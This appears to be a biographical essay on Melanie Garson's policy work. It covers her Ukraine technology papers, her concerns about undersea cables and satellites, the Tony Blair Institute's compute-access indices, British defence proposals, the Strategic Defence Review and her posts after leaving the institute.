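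Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that armies now depend on private companies for the systems commanders use to see the battlefield and make decisions, and that this weakens both sovereignty and public accountability. A company whose share price rises with its reputation in war may have different interests from the state it serves. Ukraine responded by developing Delta, its own system for mapping and managing the battle, which most of its military now uses.

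Garson's papers treated dependence on companies as a fact and looked for ways to make the companies more reliable. They largely neglected the option of reducing that dependence, as Ukraine did with Delta in one area where losing control would be most dangerous. The two approaches are compatible, and few countries could build a substitute for Starlink. But closer partnership of the kind TBI recommended could deepen the dependence it warned about, unless governments first decide which systems they must own.

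There is no record that anyone created DIDA. The closest equivalents are two groups that governments formed in 2023 to coordinate technical aid to Ukraine, though there is no evidence that either came from TBI's proposal. Estonia and Luxembourg lead the IT Coalition, which supports Ukraine's armed forces and had raised €1.1 billion by May 2025. The Tallinn Mechanism, which began with 11 states, does similar work for civilian bodies and had raised about $210 million by the end of 2024.

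Both do part of what Garson wanted by having states pool money and deal with companies together. But they help one country that is already at war, and their members don't promise to restore one another's internet. The United States is only an observer in the IT Coalition, although most of the companies the coalition wants to work with are American. Some companies still prefer to deal with Ukraine directly because they find it faster and doubt that an intermediary would do as well. DIDA would have faced the same resistance, since one of its main jobs was to act as an intermediary.

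## Work on computing power, cyber resilience and defence, and posts since leaving the institute

Garson's papers on Ukraine covered every layer of the internet stack, but by 2024 she was most worried about the bottom layer, a subject she admitted to being slightly obsessed with. That year she gave a talk at UK Cyber Week on natural disasters, politically motivated hackers and high-performance computing, then discussed it on the ITSPmagazine podcast *Hurricanes, Hacktivists, & HPCs*. She complained that companies and governments were building advanced AI tools on cables and power grids that they took for granted.

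### Cables, satellites and tractors

Taiwan best combined her worries, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, lies in an earthquake zone and is a frequent target for hackers. When an earthquake struck in April 2024, other people asked about chip supplies, but Garson thought of the undersea cables, because by her account an earthquake in 2006 had knocked out 22 of them in the area. Engineers found roughly that many breaks, but in nine cables. She also said cyber-attacks on Taiwan had risen by 3,370 per cent in 2023, ahead of its elections. Cloudflare published the same number for the last three months of that year, but it covered only attacks that flood a site with traffic, not hacking in general.

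Garson reacted similarly when the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. People on Telegram were already sharing pictures of the cable network and talking about putting the West in the dark. Garson said that damage to cables in the Red Sea later affected 24 per cent of data traffic between east and west. The most likely cause was the dragging anchor of a ship the Houthis had hit, and she did not claim that anyone had cut the cables deliberately.

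A small movement of the seabed off West Africa cut much of the region's internet access. Garson said Kenya's stock exchange had to stay open late to make up for lost trading, but Kenya is on the other side of the continent, so she or the podcast's automatic transcript may have the wrong country.

When cables fail, people turn to satellites, and Garson pointed out that this meant relying on "one very quixotic individual", Elon Musk. Satellite navigation is also vulnerable because GPS signals can be jammed. Israel does this to protect itself from attack, so phones there may wrongly show their owners in Beirut or Jordan. Near the northern border, she said, younger farm workers could not operate their GPS-guided tractors, and people in their seventies apparently had to drive them instead.

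Garson explained cyber resilience by comparing lifts with escalators in *Interview Of The Week, Melanie Garson, Cyber Resilience Expert*, an interview with Schenker that The Innovator published shortly before a conference in October 2024. People in a broken lift are stuck until someone rescues them, but they can still walk up a broken escalator. She advised organisations to "identify where is the systemic risk and then design escalators".

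The old tractor drivers were an escalator of this kind, but nobody had designed it, and it will disappear when they stop working. Deliberately keeping one means paying to train people in skills they may never need. Few organisations could afford that for everything they do, so it makes sense to start, as Garson suggested, with the failures that would bring down the whole system.

Garson advised cyber-security companies to "look down the stack". She thought they had put a lot of effort into problems such as email fraud and too little into fibre-optic cables, satellites and their ground stations. She recommended shortwave radios for households. When Western internet companies pulled out of Russia in 2022, she said, Russians who wanted outside news got their old sets down from the attic, and foreign broadcasters brought back some Russian-language programmes.

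### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Garson had just returned from a cyber-security conference in Africa, where two of the main presenters were Huawei, the Chinese network manufacturer, and Kaspersky, the Russian security company. Both had been reliable partners for African governments. She called the West "enthusiastic but fickle" because it tends to invest for a short time and leave, while China and Russia take a long-term approach. She said people in parts of South-East Asia could manage without Google's search engine but not without the networks Chinese companies had built.

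She thought this also affected diplomacy. At the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency where states negotiate technical standards, governments tend to vote with the country that supplies their infrastructure, sometimes without considering how their vote will affect the open internet. The same concern had led her to propose DIDA. However, she gave no voting figures, and some governments may have bought from Huawei because they were already close to China, in which case a different supplier would not change many votes.

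Because replacing Chinese equipment is extremely expensive, Garson was interested in a start-up that had found a way to secure data inside the fibre itself, so that it could travel safely over a cable supplied by Huawei. That would deal with spying, but the owner of a cable could still switch it off, and a country would be no less reliant on Chinese engineers for repairs.

Google and Amazon run Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing service for the Israeli government, and the war in Gaza had intensified debate over whether the companies should control how a customer uses it. Garson did not take a side, but she wanted companies to commit to a code of conduct, a position she had also taken in her work on Ukraine.

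### Who has access to computing power

Garson gave Senegal as an example of the growing technological divides between countries. She said it had bought a supercomputer to join the list of countries that had one, then left it unplugged in a basement because the country had no ecosystem in which to use it. Later in the podcast, while discussing electricity, she mentioned an "access to compute index" that "we recently did". This was the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023), which the podcast's notes link to.

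The text of the index has no byline, and its acknowledgements do not mention Garson, but they thank advisers and research assistants, so an author might not be listed there. One of the assistants is "Peter Furling", probably Pete Furlong, her co-author on the Ukraine papers. Garson's use of "we" suggests that she had some part in the project, but it is unclear how much, so the findings are best attributed to the institute.

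TBI paid the research firm Omdia to collect data on 55 countries. Omdia used 25 indicators in seven categories, covering what a country needs to use compute, such as chips, data centres, a stable electricity supply, undersea cables and trained staff. The United States had 29.3 million servers installed and China 15.8 million. Singapore had 100 times as many per person as India.

AI depends on parallel computing, in which many chips work on parts of the same problem at once. One of the main findings was that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered it from inside the country in 23 per cent of the countries studied, and none of them did in 47 per cent. The three companies together had 65 per cent of the world's cloud market.

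A company in one of those countries can still rent the service from a data centre abroad, but it then has to send its data there and accept another jurisdiction's rules, which may be impossible for a hospital or a ministry. The 47 per cent figure covers only the 55 countries in the study, and the worldwide figure is probably higher because the study left out most of the smallest and poorest states.

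Countries with frequent power cuts tended to do badly on most of the other measures. Poverty may explain part of that pattern, but data centres need electricity, and the institute concluded that stabilising the grid would often help a country more than buying a supercomputer. Garson also argued on the podcast that no number of supercomputers would improve a country's access to the cloud if its power supply was unreliable.

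The institute wanted countries with little computing power to pool it, as European states do through EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing programme. It also proposed an international fund to subsidise access and a volunteer corps of technology workers. It called this kind of cooperation "compute diplomacy", in which each country contributes what it is good at in exchange for access. Garson also used the term, mainly when discussing electricity. She suggested putting the machines that use the most power in places with plentiful clean energy, such as Norway, and letting other countries use them remotely.

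The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* added 12 countries, including Egypt, Vietnam and Colombia, bringing the total to 67. It dropped seven indicators that duplicated others or made little difference, and added four covering growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, the supply of clean energy and dependence on imported energy. Because both the countries and the indicators changed, overall comparisons with the previous edition are unreliable.

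The new edition found that Europe and North America had 60 per cent of the world's installed servers and 17 per cent of its people. Sub-Saharan African countries averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Electricity had also become a problem for rich countries. Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands had limited new data-centre connections to their grids, and slow planning decisions were holding Britain back.

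The 2024 edition also warned of a "security dilemma", in which each side's attempt to make itself safer frightens the other into doing the same. China had stopped declaring its new supercomputers to the main international ranking, so its rivals could no longer tell how much capacity it had. They might build more out of fear, and smaller countries might then have to choose a side to be sure of getting any compute.

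Both editions had advisers from companies that sell computing. Oracle, Graphcore and Fujitsu had people on the steering committee in 2023, and Nvidia and Microsoft joined them in 2024. The committee also had independent members, and there is no sign that the companies altered the results. But the reports encourage governments to invest in compute and partner with large technology firms, advice that suits the advisers' employers. Readers need other sources to judge whether a poor country should spend its money on compute rather than something else.

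### Rethinking British defence

On 11 June 2024, three weeks before a general election, the Tony Blair Institute published *Reimagining Defence and Security*, a long paper on what the next British government should do about defence. TLV Sparks's biography of Garson refers to "her work on Reimagining Defence", which must mean this paper. The paper's acknowledgements list outside experts but not the institute's own staff, so they can't be used to check the biography. Like the compute index, it is in a field she covered, but how much she contributed is unknown.

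The paper argued that Britain faced more enemies and was less certain of help. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were cooperating more closely, and the United States might not stay committed to Europe. Only the United States and China, which together spent more on defence than the next 38 countries combined, could project full military power alone. Technology was also changing how armies fight. In Ukraine, a typical assault group of 12 to 16 soldiers now went into action with about as many drone operators. Defenders often had to shoot down cheap drones with expensive missiles, which favours the attacker even when every missile hits.

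The institute's main proposals were:

- A National Security Team in Downing Street would set defence strategy for the next two, five and ten years, with a separate centre to study threats 20 to 30 years away.
- Britain would mass-produce cheap drones that it could afford to lose, and work with European allies to fill the gaps that a reduction in American support would leave, especially in air defence and long-range missiles.
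- A new agency would help small technology companies sell to the Ministry of Defence, and the ministry's two innovation units would get at least £50 million more a year.
- All military training would cover basic digital skills, and the forces would stop rejecting so many recruits because of their medical records.
- A taskforce would plan what each part of government would do in a major war, much as the Government War Book did during the Cold War.

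Britain already had a national security adviser and a secretariat in the Cabinet Office, so the first proposal would largely have moved control closer to the prime minister. This could settle arguments between departments faster, but prime ministers have little time, and a strategy that depends on their attention may lose direction when they lose interest.

The proposed increase of £50 million for innovation was small, at less than 0.2 per cent of the nearly £30 billion a year that the ministry was spending on procurement, according to the paper's figures. The government went much further in 2025, when it set up a single body, UK Defence Innovation, with a budget of £400 million a year. There is no evidence that it did so because of TBI.

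Two of the less prominent recommendations resemble what Garson was saying in interviews that year. The paper called for more surveillance of cables and other equipment on the seabed, using satellites and underwater drones. It also suggested that Britain help to finance new satellites for OneWeb, a European-owned competitor to Starlink. The Ukraine papers had mostly been about making companies such as SpaceX more dependable. Paying for a second network would give Britain an alternative if SpaceX proved unreliable.

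### The Strategic Defence Review

According to her TLV Sparks biography, Garson contributed to the "Review and Challenge" stage of the defence review that Keir Starmer launched in July 2024, after winning the election. Governments had carried out such reviews themselves since the Second World War, but three outsiders led this one, including Lord Robertson, a former secretary-general of NATO. The biography calls it the "UK Security Defence Review", but this is the only review that fits the description.

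The reviewers began by publishing 24 propositions about defence and asking the public, companies and other institutions to respond. Officials split some of the propositions and added others, bringing the total to 35. The team received about 8,000 submissions and used AI to sort them. Panels of outside experts then looked for weaknesses in the arguments. One reviewer told MPs that each panel had a specialist chair and four or five other members. There were 27 panels, according to a correction in the UK Parliament transcript.

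The panels met in October and November 2024, so Garson was probably still at TBI or just leaving. She would have been one of roughly 150 experts. The panels tested other people's submissions before the reviewers drafted their recommendations. Members therefore had a chance to stop bad ideas, but it is very hard to trace what any of them contributed to the recommendations.

The source for her part in the review is her biography, not an official list. In October 2024 an MP asked the government who was on the panels. Parallel Parliament's *Strategic Defence Review* (2024) reproduces the reply from the defence minister Luke Pollard, who said the reviewers had chosen the experts and the membership was still changing. Her subject and the timing of the defence paper make the claim plausible, but a reader who needs proof would need to find a published list of members.

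The reviewers' report came out in June 2025. The government accepted all the report's recommendations, according to the Defence Committee's *One-off Session with the reviewers who led the Strategic Defence Review* (2025).

### Work since leaving TBI

Garson left TBI between early October 2024 and the end of January 2025. Schenker's interview gives her job there as current just before 8 October 2024, and MWC Barcelona referred to it in the past tense by the end of January. Neither source gives a reason for her departure.

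The Jio Institute biography says Garson "currently directs research and insights" at ISTARI, which helps companies prepare for cyber-attacks and works with a group of security firms it calls a collective. It is unclear whether she still does. ISTARI's leadership page lists nine executives, the heads of its partner companies, and its board, but not Garson, though a research director might be too junior to appear there. The biography for her talk at Tech Show London in March 2026 doesn't mention ISTARI either. It says only that she advises leaders around the world on resilience and on the risks and opportunities of technology.

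The evidence for her adjunct fellowship at the Council on Geostrategy is much stronger, because the think tank announced it itself. It lists her expertise as cyber security, emerging technologies and "defence resilience". An adjunct fellow is normally an outside specialist who contributes to a think tank while working mainly elsewhere. The post is named after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who published what many regard as the first computer program.

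The Council on Geostrategy's announcement is undated, but Garson held the fellowship by about February 2026, when France 24 interviewed her about the AI summit in New Delhi and world leaders' attempt to find a common position on governing AI. The Council noted the interview as an appearance by its adjunct fellow. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used the summit to call for responsible rules and wider access to the technology. Access had been the theme of the compute index, but the Council's one-line notice does not give Garson's view of Modi's proposal.

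She has also joined the advisory board of the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026), an American non-profit. The board's other members include Chris Miller, a Tufts University historian who wrote a well-known book on the struggle to control the chip industry.

Since leaving TBI, Garson has presented her views mainly in talks and broadcast interviews, which leave less of a written record than policy papers. Her fullest public account of dependence on foreign technology is still the 2024 podcast. The title of her London talk on 5 March 2026, "Hydra-Power: How to Thrive through Geopolitical Uncertainty", hints at a more ambitious idea of resilience than the broken escalator that people can still use. The Hydra of Greek myth grew two heads whenever someone cut one off, so a system like it would come out of an attack stronger than before.
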